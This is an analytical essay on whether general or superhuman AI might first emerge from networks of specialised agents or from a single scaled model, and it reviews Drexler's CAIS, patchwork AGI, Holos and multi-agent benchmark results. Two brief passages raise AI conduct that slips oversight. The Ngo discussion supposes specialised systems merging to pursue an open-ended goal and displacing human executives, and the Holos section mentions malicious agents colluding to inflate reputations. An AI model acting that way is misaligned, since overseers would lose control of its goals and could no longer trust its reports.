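# General intelligence from collectives and computational substrates: how it might arise, when, and what would count

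## The claim, its versions and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Most forecasts of AGI describe a single model that one laboratory trains, tests and releases. A smaller body of work describes general ability that first appears, or grows furthest, in something larger than any one model. Candidates include a network of specialised programs, a huge number of copies of one program, a population of programs that copy and change one another, and the Internet together with the people who use it.

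The idea is decades older than language models, but it has come back since 2025 because AI agents have become common. In current usage, an agent is a program, usually a language model with tools, that pursues a task over many steps and can hand parts of the work to other agents. The idea's present defenders include researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. Its defenders support different versions of it, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one version for evidence for another.

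### Terms

The definition of AGI affects whether a network or a single model seems more likely to achieve it first. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. No individual human meets that standard, since people who can draft a contract mostly cannot read an X-ray. The definition describes something closer to a workforce than to a person, so it favours networks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower standard of roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. A single model could meet that standard well before it could do everything that people do.

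Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all tasks. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They specify 2010 because experts with later tools could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Comparing ASI with a group also lets them avoid deciding whether a million copies of one model are one system or a million.

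A collective is any group of people, software agents or both whose joint output we judge as a single result. A company is a collective, and so is a group of agents that produces one report.

"Computational substrate" has two senses. It can mean the hardware a computation runs on. Genewein and colleagues use the word this way when they list "substrate independence" among the advantages of digital intelligence, meaning that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer. The hardware affects the AI's speed and cost but doesn't change the program. The term can also mean the shared medium in which programs or documents meet, link up, copy and change. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, called the Web a prime candidate for the "substrate of a global brain", referring to its architecture of cross-linked documents on many machines. In this sense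 the substrate matters a great deal, because its rules determine what can connect to what and which changes last.

### Four claims

Writers on the subject often run together four claims:

1. Patchwork: the first AGI will be a network of narrower agents, none of them general alone.
2. Many AGIs: superintelligence will come from large numbers of AGIs working together.
3. Always collective: intelligence has always belonged to groups, human intelligence included, so machine intelligence will too.
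4. Undesigned: general intelligence can evolve in a computing medium without anyone designing it.

The patchwork claim predicts a period in which some network qualifies as AGI while every agent in it, tested alone, falls short. If a single model reached AGI first, that would refute this claim but not the others. Tomašev and colleagues, who coined "patchwork AGI", warn that there may be no clear moment when such a system arrives. Observers would have to look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone. Monitoring for this is not yet standard, even among people who take the hypothesis seriously. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions to govern economies of autonomous agents. It includes monitoring of individual agents and pairs, but states that it has no analysis of the network as a whole, which is the level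 at which this group ability would appear.

The many-AGIs claim assumes that AGI exists, however it came about. Its distinctive prediction is that joint ability keeps rising with the number of members and the quality of their organisation, even if individual models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that models stop improving because systems trained mainly on human concepts cannot form new ones. Even then, they suggest, more copies, faster computers and better organisation could make a collective far more capable than a single AGI. They also say that nobody yet knows which kinds of problem this holds for, or whether a larger group is a better use of computation than a larger model. If a larger model were always the better use, the claim could be true but have little practical importance.

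The always-collective claim is harder to test. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also apply it within a single model, where they find something like a debate among several perspectives. But if one model reasoning by itself counts as a society, a lone AGI would confirm the claim as readily as a network would. Unlike the other claims, this one predicts that reasoning works because of exchange between differing perspectives, so suppressing that exchange should reduce accuracy even within one system.

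Engineers build every part of a patchwork, though nobody plans the whole. The undesigned claim assumes no engineered parts. It predicts that abilities nobody specified, and eventually general ones, will appear in a population of programs given only a medium to run in and some source of variation, and that the medium's rules will shape what appears. Genewein and colleagues raise a milder possibility, that ASI might organise itself under evolutionary pressure and market dynamics. They start from a population of finished AGIs rather than simple programs, and they describe emergence in such systems as poorly understood.

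These positions are mostly compatible. Someone can expect the first AGI to be a single model and ASI to consist of millions of copies of it. Only the patchwork claim contradicts the standard forecast about what comes first.

### From the society of mind to the agent economy

In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave an early version of the idea, applied to the human mind. He wrote that one can build a mind from "many little parts, each mindless by itself", which he called agents. Today's AI agents can write software or search the literature, whereas each of Minsky's does something so simple that it needs no thought. The agents must also join "in certain very special ways", and the hard part of his theory is specifying those ways. The book lends support to the general idea that a whole can be intelligent when its parts are not, but it gives no reason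 to think that a network of separately owned programs, joined for commercial convenience, will have the right connections.

Seven years later, Vinge (1993) added a forecast to the idea. *The Coming Technological Singularity* listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity; interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman; and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. For the single-machine route, he quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design still better machines. Vinge thought people paid too little attention to the alternatives. Of the projects he recommended, he wrote that the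 use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest and might arrive before anything else. He offered modest evidence for this, namely his belief that the computer systems of the day would have collapsed under their own complexity without administrators helping one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

Vinge also raised a difficulty that still applies to the many-AGIs claim. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. The same question applies to a thousand dogs. Genewein and colleagues think the answer changes when the minds are human-level. If there were millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows, they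 would find it hard to argue that nothing superintelligent had appeared. Research organisations provide some support for this view, since they solve problems that no member could solve alone. Vinge's own guess gives some support to both views, since he expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a Society of Mind "with some very competent components".

Vinge had not explained how a network would wake up. Three years later, Heylighen and Bollen tried to, and their paper is the most concrete of the early proposals. They started from memory in the brain, where connections between concepts that a person often uses together grow stronger. The Web could copy this by strengthening the links that many users follow and weakening the rest. If people went from page A to B and then to C, it could also try a direct link from A to C and another from B back to A. Links with enough traffic would stay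 visible. Heylighen and Bollen tested the rule on a small web of randomly connected words, and users' choices reorganised it by meaning.

The next stage was search by "spreading activation". A query gives certain pages an initial activation score. Each page passes activation along its links in proportion to their strength, and a page that receives it from several directions adds it up. Heylighen and Bollen gave the example of an owner whose dog keeps licking a mirror. There may be no page about dogs, licking and mirrors, but activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and so find a page on animals that touch glass surfaces. Small programs would carry the activation. These were also called agents, and they could copy themselves at each fork, with a cut-off to stop them multiplying out of control. In a last stage the network would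 form new concepts and rules from its own data.

Only the word experiment produced a result; the rest was a design. The Web later supplied much of the raw material for machine intelligence, but in a different way from that design, when companies trained individual models on its text. This history gives some support to both sides, because a vast collective wrote the text but the learning took place inside single systems.

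In a historical review, Heylighen sorted earlier versions of the global brain by whether they pictured a social organism, a universal store of knowledge or a new level of consciousness, and proposed replacing these metaphors with a scientific model. He then took a stronger position in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, arguing that superhuman intelligence can emerge *only* in a distributed network of people, computers and other technologies. He reasoned that intelligence needs rich sensory and motor contact with the world, which a closed AI system lacks. That premise looks weaker now than in 2012, given how much models have achieved with text. However, laboratories have since moved much of their training towards interactive tasks, which suggests that contact with an environment does matter. Interest in the global brain has also revived with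 language models, and *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, a 2024 philosophy paper, discusses whether one already exists.

The standard definition of collective superintelligence comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes it as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom fixed the comparison to the early twenty-first century because human groups have grown far more capable over history. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises his view that such a system is strongest on tasks that can be split into parts for many workers to do at once. Existing companies are collective intelligences, but they fall well short of Bostrom's threshold. *Are corporations superintelligent* observes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone,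 but that no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move.

Bostrom's parts were whole minds, but Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (2019) used bounded, task-specific services instead. Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler's model as a precedent for patchwork AGI. Their paper came from Google DeepMind in December 2025, the essay by Evans and colleagues came from Google in March 2026, and *From AGI to ASI* came from DeepMind that June. This is a narrow range of sources. Matija Franklin is an author of both DeepMind papers, and the later one reuses much of the earlier one's reasoning about groups, including the comparison with a research institution that outdoes any polymath, so the two papers are not independent support for their shared conclusion.

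### One model first

The opposing view to the patchwork claim is that one model, scaled up and trained further, will reach AGI before any network of lesser ones. The best evidence for this view is that performance has improved along fairly regular curves as model size, data and computation have grown. Genewein and colleagues treat several routes to AGI as open, but note that scaling is the only one with past data that can be used to fit a forecast. They estimate that each year computation per dollar improves about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms make each unit of computation go about 3 times further. Multiplied together, these give roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a factor of ten billion if sustained for a decade.

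That figure cannot decide between the two camps, since the same computation could train one enormous model or run a great many small ones. What tips the balance for advocates of scaling is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation of 2019 that general methods which exploit more computation keep beating methods built on human-devised rules. A hand-made arrangement of specialists and routers looks, from there, like one more clever structure that the next model will make unnecessary. (The reply would be that agents can learn how to organise themselves, in which case nobody has to devise the structure by hand.)

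Few people think current methods are enough for general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that models still need, among other things, far longer working memory and the ability to keep learning after release. On the single-system view, these are improvements to the same kind of model, and large research communities are already working on them.

Present-day collectives also provide a good argument for the single-system side. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation in them is often superficial, because the "specialists" are frequently one generalist model given different instructions and the gains tend to come from working in parallel. In those cases, most of the generality is already in the one model.

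Tomašev and colleagues started from the opposite observation, that no single model came close to the full range of human skills. As part of their evidence, they noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. That evidence has dated quickly. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier models can now translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, though at a steep price. Long software tasks are a small part of what people do, so models' skills could remain uneven, but the more human skills one model covers, the less a patchwork can add.

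The other argument is economic. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper systems that are good enough, and a market of specialised agents develops. This convincingly explains why there will be many agents, but it does not show that none of them will be general. An economy full of cheap specialists could exist alongside one expensive model that is already general. The patchwork claim holds only if the specialists together reach general ability before such a model exists, which depends on how much human work they can cover between them and how much it costs to connect them.

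## Specialised systems that together cover every task

Tomašev and colleagues describe in detail how narrow agents could together cover human work. Most of the steps they describe rely on things that already exist. They have since revised the account.

### How a patchwork would form

AI models have uneven skills. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add to this unevenness when they turn a model into an agent by writing a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A harness built for processing insurance claims may make the agent better at claims and worse at everything else. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect agents to specialise even when their underlying models are similar.

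To combine their abilities, specialised agents need a way to find one another and a common format for requests and results. Two published standards provide much of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

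Their worked example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and news to analyse trends. Agent A then writes the summary, completing a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

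The example makes the mechanism clear, but the agents' joint ability depends on which agent has which tool. If a developer gave one agent the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code, that agent might well write the report by itself. A more convincing example would involve a skill that an agent can't gain just by being given a tool.

A patchwork might become general gradually, as agents with new skills join, or suddenly, if someone adds a better orchestrator to a network that already has the right specialists. Tomašev and colleagues don't rule out a patchwork with no orchestrator, in which agents ask one another for help directly or buy skills in a market. They also allow a patchwork to include people. Any office with a few AI tools can do general work, so to keep the idea from becoming trivial, they require the AI agents to set the objectives and coordinate the work,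 while people do narrow or physical jobs. Even then, they count the mixed group as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense.

They also expect software agents to coordinate better than people do. Agents can exchange information very fast, and one coordinator can deal with every member without layers of management. Members may also be copies of one model, which should reduce conflict between them. But copies of one model have the same gaps, and the rest of the account relies on members filling each other's gaps.

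### Cheap specialists and costly hand-offs

Tomašev and colleagues point out that even if frontier models became much cheaper, a custom specialist might still cost slightly less, so the economic argument for specialists could still hold. AGI would then be a "state of affairs", an economy of agents that people direct and check.

How soon that happens depends on the cost of connecting the agents. Firms that adopted electricity or information technology first had to reorganise, and their measured productivity dipped before it rose. Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar pattern with agents. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come late, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow very quickly.

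This argument includes no cost figures and deals mainly with the price of running an agent. Each specialist's few customers also have to pay for building, testing and updating it, whereas the developer of a general model can spread those costs over all its uses. Errors can also occur when one agent passes work to another, and they can cost more than the agents themselves.

Suppose a task has five steps that must all succeed, and specialists get each step right 95% of the time. Each step begins with a hand-off, the first from the orchestrator, and 98% of hand-offs give the specialist the right files and an accurate account of the earlier work. The specialists then complete the task with probability $(0.95 \times 0.98)^5$, or about 70%. A generalist that gets each step right 90% of the time and needs no hand-offs succeeds with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. If only 90% of hand-offs work, the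 specialists' chance of success falls to 46%.

| Arrangement | Success per step, including the hand-off | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 98% hand-offs | 93.1% | 70% | 49% |
| One generalist | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Specialists, 90% hand-offs | 85.5% | 46% | 21% |

The specialists do better whenever their success rate on a step, multiplied by the reliability of a hand-off, exceeds the generalist's success rate. Here that requires hand-offs to work at least 94.7% of the time. If hand-offs work 98% of the time, a generalist only has to improve from 90% to about 93% per step to match the specialists. Longer tasks don't change which system does better, but they increase that system's relative advantage.

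These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that failures are independent and that nobody catches them. But if a checker catches half of all failed steps and allows one retry of each, the specialists with good hand-offs rise to 83% and the generalist to 75%, so the gap narrows.

With the same numbers and poor hand-offs, the specialists fail about 54 tasks in 100 and the generalist fails 41. If each failure costs the customer 100 dollars, the specialists must be about 13 dollars cheaper per task to be worth using. If the generalist charges only two dollars per task, the specialists would be the worse choice even if they were free.

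*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) defends a kind of general intelligence that would need hardly any hand-offs. It argues that human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in particular fields, so an "archipelago" of separate expert systems would deserve to be called generally intelligent as well. Isolated experts lose no information in hand-offs, but they can't produce the financial report, which requires searching, reading and calculation in sequence, as much paid work does.

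### Services that build new services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, set out a more ambitious version of the idea before language models were in wide use. He argued that developers make AI systems through research and development, which is a collection of tasks. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate those too. AI technology would then keep improving without any single system rewriting itself.

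Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. A service is a bounded task that a system performs on request, such as translating a document. One of the services is developing new ones, which makes them comprehensive even though no fixed list of specialists could cover everything people might ask for. Drexler (2019) summarised this in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". In Drexler's model, AI services also help to interpret a request, suggest ways to meet it, ask for clarification, and build and test something new.

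He also proposed a way to match requests to services at scale. Tasks and services would each have a position in a high-dimensional space where similar things lie close together, so a new task could go to the services nearest to it. Some services would only coordinate others.

Drexler expected highly capable services to exist before general agents, which he thought would then add little value. He pointed out that superhuman abilities today belong to organisations, and that people divide knowledge and labour whenever they do something complex. He also noted that AI systems trained on tasks that seem indivisible learn to divide the labour internally. This last observation also counts against his view, because it means a single model can get the benefits of specialisation without a network.

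### The case for general agents

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with a good deal of this. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly every cognitive task as well as any human. For example, a system could learn from court documents to do most of what lawyers do without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that bundles of services could remain competitive, because making each service less powerful makes it easier to ensure that it is safe but harder to combine the services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

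One of Ngo's reasons was that many tasks don't split cleanly. While writing his review, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he constantly revised. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. He didn't object to all modules, only to those whose roles people must specify, or at least understand, because systems that learn their own structure had already been outperforming those with a human-made structure.

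Ngo also argued that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in one system, and better still if that system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Translation, Drexler's favourite example of a service, supports this point. He wrote that a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. The task is narrow, but a system that knew all of that would be useful for much more. Something like this has since happened, with general language models that translate, write code and answer questions about chemistry.

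Combining modules to perform an unfamiliar task takes a broad understanding of the world, so Ngo suspected that the orchestrator doing this would need general abilities of its own. He guessed that Drexler would reply by dividing the orchestrator into services too, and that they would then disagree about how well a divided orchestrator could compete. The patchwork claim requires that no member be general alone, and the orchestrator is the member most likely to break that condition.

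Specialised systems might also merge for the sake of efficiency. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and its separate systems might merge into one that pursues an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority. He argued that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that an AI able to make excellent decisions could equally well give a person excellent options to choose from. His point about authority seems stronger than his point about quality, since the people who would have to approve the change would lose their jobs.

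Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contrasts tools, which compute and leave every action to a person, with agents, which act for themselves and learn from the results. He argues that agents will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money, because every problem is fundamentally a problem of learning which actions work best. If he is right, this weakens any version of Drexler's model in which services only advise, but it barely weakens patchwork AGI, in which all the specialists are already agents. A program can act and learn from the results within one narrow field, so the advantage of agents over tools doesn't show that generalists will beat specialists.

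### A mathematical argument for specialists

Drexler and his critics argued mostly from examples. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that systems of specialised agents have a mathematical advantage over a single model. They report no experiments, so their case depends on their assumptions.

The first half concerns compromise. Suppose there are $K$ kinds of task, and task $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the work. Each task has its own best setting of a model's parameters, $\theta_k^*$. A single model must use one setting, $\theta$, for everything. Its extra error, compared with a separate specialist for each task, is roughly

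$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_k^*)^{\top} H_k\,(\theta-\theta_k^*)$$

where $H_k$ measures how sharply the error on task $k$ rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Liao and colleagues call this penalty the Average Trap. It is zero only if all the tasks share the same best setting, and they argue that it grows as the range of tasks widens.

The second half concerns data. A learner with no prior information about a problem's structure needs far more examples as the number of dimensions, or independent ways in which inputs can vary, rises. Liao and colleagues suppose that all tasks together span a large number of dimensions, $D$, while each task spans at most a much smaller number, $d$. With $N$ training examples, the single model's error is proportional to $N^{-1/D}$, and the error of a system that sends each input to the right specialist is proportional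 to $K N^{-1/d}$. Halving the error therefore takes $2^D$ times as much data for the single model and $2^d$ times as much for the specialists. If $D$ is 30 and $d$ is 5, these factors are about a billion and 32.

Much of this gap arises because Liao and colleagues assume that the specialists know how the world divides into tasks and that the single model doesn't. A single model could also learn this division. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models, in which a learned gate sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, fit the same routing equations, and they treat the success of those models as support for their premise. But developers train a mixture-of-experts model as one model. The proof therefore supports routing, whether it happens between agents or inside a single network. Liao and colleagues reply that agents can also reason over many steps, use tools and form more complicated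 arrangements. These differences are real, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

The two halves of the argument are also hard to reconcile. In the second, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all of its training data. Such a model may be able to do well on every task at once, with little or no compromise between tasks. The formula for the Average Trap also holds only when the best settings for different tasks are fairly close together, but Liao and colleagues want to apply it to the enormous variety of tasks that AGI must handle.

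The model also assumes that different tasks use entirely separate features of the input. Liao and colleagues describe this as the best case for agents and relax it in an appendix, where the agents' advantage shrinks as tasks overlap and disappears when they overlap completely. Even there, practice at one task never improves performance at another, so a generalist can at best match the agents. The model therefore leaves out cases like Drexler's translator, which gets better by knowing chemistry.

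Routing errors come last. The main comparison assumes that the router always, or nearly always, picks the right specialist. Liao and colleagues then work out what happens when it doesn't, and find that errors become more common as the number of specialists grows. They suggest that agents can collect unlimited feedback from the world to train the router, though that works only where somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. Their combined limit on the error is

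$$\frac{K C}{N^{1/d}} + \Delta(K)\,\epsilon(K)$$

$C$ is a constant, $\epsilon(K)$ is how often the router chooses wrongly, and $\Delta(K)$ is the loss from a wrong choice. Liao and colleagues say that the second term grows as $K$ rises. The first term also grows, because $K$ is in its numerator, so the limit as written is lowest with a single agent. They say instead that the first term falls, which makes some intermediate number of agents best. An intermediate optimum could exist if dividing the work more finely made each task simpler and so reduced $d$, but the formula keeps $d$ fixed.

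For agents that pass work along a chain or network, Liao and colleagues multiply the agents' probabilities of success, as in the five-step example. They claim that the advantage over a single model survives as long as a measure of how errors spread through the network is finite. But the measure is finite for almost any arrangement of a finite network without loops, good or bad. More usefully, they recommend putting checks after long chains, where errors have built up, and before critical decisions. They also blame the failures of existing multi-agent systems on poor design. They may be right, but failures could never be evidence against the theory if all of them were attributed to poor design.

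### Holos and its million agents

Three people who wrote that paper also helped build a large system on the same principles. In *Holos*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the system, a public platform that they intend as a foundation for AGI based on collective intelligence. It contains 1,052,065 agents, which all fit on an ordinary server with 8 GB of memory.

The system can have a million agents because almost all of them are inactive and exist only as stored job profiles. A language model generates each profile from a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a privacy-focused senior analyst who produces charts for financial reports. Profiles average 739 bytes. When a job arrives, the system gives the selected profile a language model and a set of tools and starts it running. Every agent begins from the same template, with the same basic ability to handle files and run commands.

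When a user makes a request, an orchestrator divides it into a graph of subtasks without assigning them to agents. A dispatcher then searches for agents whose profiles resemble each subtask, much as Drexler had proposed, and invites others to bid. It ranks the candidates by relevance, past performance, price and the user's constraints. A separate evaluator scores each result out of ten, and the orchestrator decides whether to continue, try again or change the plan. If no suitable agent is available or every attempt fails, the orchestrator tries to do the work itself. This fallback is sensible, but it requires the orchestrator to have the breadth that Ngo expected an overseer to need.

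Nie and colleagues first tested whether the system could find the right agent. They hid one specialist with an unusual skill in populations of different sizes and gave the orchestrator a task that required it. The search took three rounds and about 70 seconds with up to 100,000 agents, and an average of 3.27 rounds and more than 180 seconds with a million. This is good evidence that agents can find one another in a very large directory, which is one of the steps a patchwork needs. But the test ended when the task reached the specialist, so it did not show whether the specialist could do the task well.

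The second test comes closer to the patchwork claim. Nie and colleagues took 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, and deliberately made a varying share of the chosen agents fail. The system's success rate stayed between 34.6% and 38.6% at every failure rate. When all the agents first assigned failed, it reached 36.6%, although the average number of attempts rose from about 1 to 6.

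Nie and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a population that large contains many substitutes with overlapping skills. Redundancy helps reliability, but the result suggests that the agents are largely interchangeable rather than complementary specialists, as one might expect when they share a template. If the first choice had a skill that the others lacked, losing it should have hurt performance. The evaluation also gives no score for a single model working alone on the same questions, so it can't show whether the group achieved anything its best member could not.

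Nie and colleagues tested the market in simulation, with artificial tasks and agents of preset ability. Agents' income ended up ranked almost exactly by ability, with a correlation of about 0.998. In another run, excellent agents received 87.5% of the work, mediocre ones 9.6% and malicious ones 2.9%. The payment rules can therefore reward ability when the evaluator recognises good work. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that fake identities and collusion could still inflate reputations.

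The Holos paper's only direct comparison with a single agent is an anecdote about making an illustrated novel. The single agent generated pictures and inserted them, while Holos also cropped them and added lettering without being told to. The paper presents this as collective intelligence, but it could equally come from an orchestrator reviewing its work, which a single agent could also do.

### Whether one model already covers the skills

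Holos is very large, but its tests don't show a group that is general while its members are not. Whether such a group could still arise before a single general model depends on how far single models are from being general.

The three-hour limit on software tasks that Tomašev and colleagues cited no longer holds for the best models. METR, the research organisation behind that measurement, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take skilled humans that long. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. A general inability to sustain long tasks is therefore no longer a good reason to expect a patchwork of specialised systems first.

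Uneven skill is a better reason. Liao and colleagues note that no single model leads on every benchmark. But a model that comes second on a test can still have the skill being tested, and AGI at the level of a typical person doesn't require first place in anything. A patchwork also needs other agents that can fill each model's gaps. If developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, the models will probably share many weaknesses, and connecting them won't help. A calculator or a database can fill some gaps, but a single model can use those tools too.

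Other gaps come from restricted access rather than lack of ability. A hospital may refuse to give an outside system its patient records, and a bank may let only its own agent move money. These restrictions give organisations a lasting reason to keep separate agents and connect them, however capable frontier models become. But the agents in such a network could all be copies of one general model with different access permissions. In that case the model would have reached AGI first, and the network would be a collection of AGIs.

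## Many agents on one task: what is gained and what coordination costs

Even a network of copies of one model might do more than a single copy. The most obvious gain is speed, because several agents can work at once. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so several agents can cover more of a large archive if each reads a different part. And an agent that hasn't seen the reasoning behind a piece of work may notice mistakes that the first agent missed. Simple arithmetic limits the gain in speed, but how much ability a group gains has to be measured by experiment.

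### How much faster a group can be

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, sets an upper limit on speed. Suppose $n$ workers can share a fraction $p$ of a job, while the rest has to happen in sequence. They finish faster than one worker by a factor of

$$S(n)=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}$$

If 90% of the work can be divided among agents, 10 agents finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 finish 9.2 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, no matter how many agents work on it, because the sequential tenth takes as long as it did before. Making 99% of the work divisible would raise the limit to 100 times. In a large group, shrinking the sequential part therefore often helps more than adding agents.

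People often do the sequential part of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code took 80% of the time and review took 20%, instantaneous writing would make the whole process only five times faster.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend communicating. If every agent can exchange messages with every other, a group of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ channels, which is 45 for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. Frederick Brooks used the same argument in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to explain why adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. A group that sends every message through one coordinator needs only $n-1$ channels.

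The table below shows the effect for a job that is 90% divisible, assuming each channel adds 0.01% of the time one agent would need for the whole job.

| Agents | Pairwise channels | Speed-up if communication is free | Speed-up if all agents communicate | Speed-up through one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 21 | 210 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
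| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.9 | 0.02 | 5.0 |

The overhead per channel is invented, but any fixed overhead gives the group a best size. Here the best size is 21 agents if they all communicate with each other and about 95 if they use a coordinator. The table leaves out the hand-off errors a coordinator can add when it summarises messages.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A faster group is not necessarily a more able one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether teams of agents complete more tasks than one agent when both have the same tools, instructions and budget for reasoning. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

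- Independent: agents work without any contact, and a final step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the parts, checks the results and can ask for more work.
- Decentralised: agents discuss the task with one another for several rounds and try to reach agreement.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents can also contact one another.

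Most teams had three working agents. Kim and colleagues tested these five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The table gives the single agents' average success rate on each benchmark and the relative difference from that average for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
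|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer work | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
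| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The teams' success rate rose as high as 63.1% on financial research and fell as low as 17% on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%, so the benefit of a team depends largely on the task.

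Records of the runs suggest why. On a financial question, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to study these topics one after another and ran out of budget before it had covered any of them in depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone on the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

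The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per attempt, or several pages of text. Three agents sharing that budget can each do little reasoning, and they use some of their tokens on messages. A larger budget might therefore reduce the losses on sequential tasks. Kim and colleagues' figures also cast some doubt on whether the budgets were equal. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents, at 45.2% against 46.6%, but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens. They must have used nearly five times as many tokens in total, so the matching cannot have covered all the tokens used, and the difference, if anything, favoured the teams.

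### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens used in each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent teams could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed more than half of their tasks. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Independent teams, for example, failed 63% of tasks, while single agents failed 53%.

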